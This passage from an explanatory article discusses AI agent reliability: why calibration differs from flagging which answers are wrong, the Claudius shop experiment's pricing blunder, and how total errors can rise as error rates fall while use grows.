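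The second agent would be much more useful if it could flag the answers she should check. Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but this isn't the same as identifying their failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on each one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help her decide which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent was more confident about a task it had completed than about one it had failed. Chance would give 50%. On Princeton's tracker, the best agent on this measure scored 75%, while the agent with the highest accuracy scored only 54%.

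When an agent gives no useful warning, people tend to check the parts of its work that they would find difficult themselves. A manager who did this with Claudius would have checked its suppliers but not its prices. Claudius quickly found suppliers for Dutch chocolate milk, but it charged for a drink beside a fridge full of free ones.

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of checking, was the most common concern about AI. How much unreliability matters depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. An assistant that is right 90% of the time can be very useful to a programmer who reviews every suggestion. It would be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own and nobody could predict which ones it would get wrong.

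### Fewer errors per task, more errors in total

The number of silly errors can rise even as the error rate falls. If the rate falls tenfold but people use the model 12 times as much, it makes 20% more errors.

Whether an individual user notices the improvement depends on where the extra tasks come from. If the model has 12 times as many users, each sees a tenth as many errors as before. If the same users give it 12 times as much work, each sees 20% more errors. The second case is realistic for agents, because a person who used to ask a chatbot for a recipe may now have an agent plan the week's meals, compare prices and order the food.

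The public sees only the errors that somebody notices and passes on, so

visible errors = tasks × error rate × share that people report.

The last factor can move in either direction. A blunder by a system that solves olympiad problems makes a better story than the same blunder by GPT-2, so people may be more likely to share it. But people also lose interest, as Anthropic's staff did with Claudius, and an agent's mistakes may go unreported because nobody reads its work.

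A company could measure the error rate directly by sampling real tasks at random, with users' permission, and having people grade the results. If it did this for each new model and published the number of tasks and errors, outsiders could see whether silly mistakes were becoming rarer or only getting less attention.
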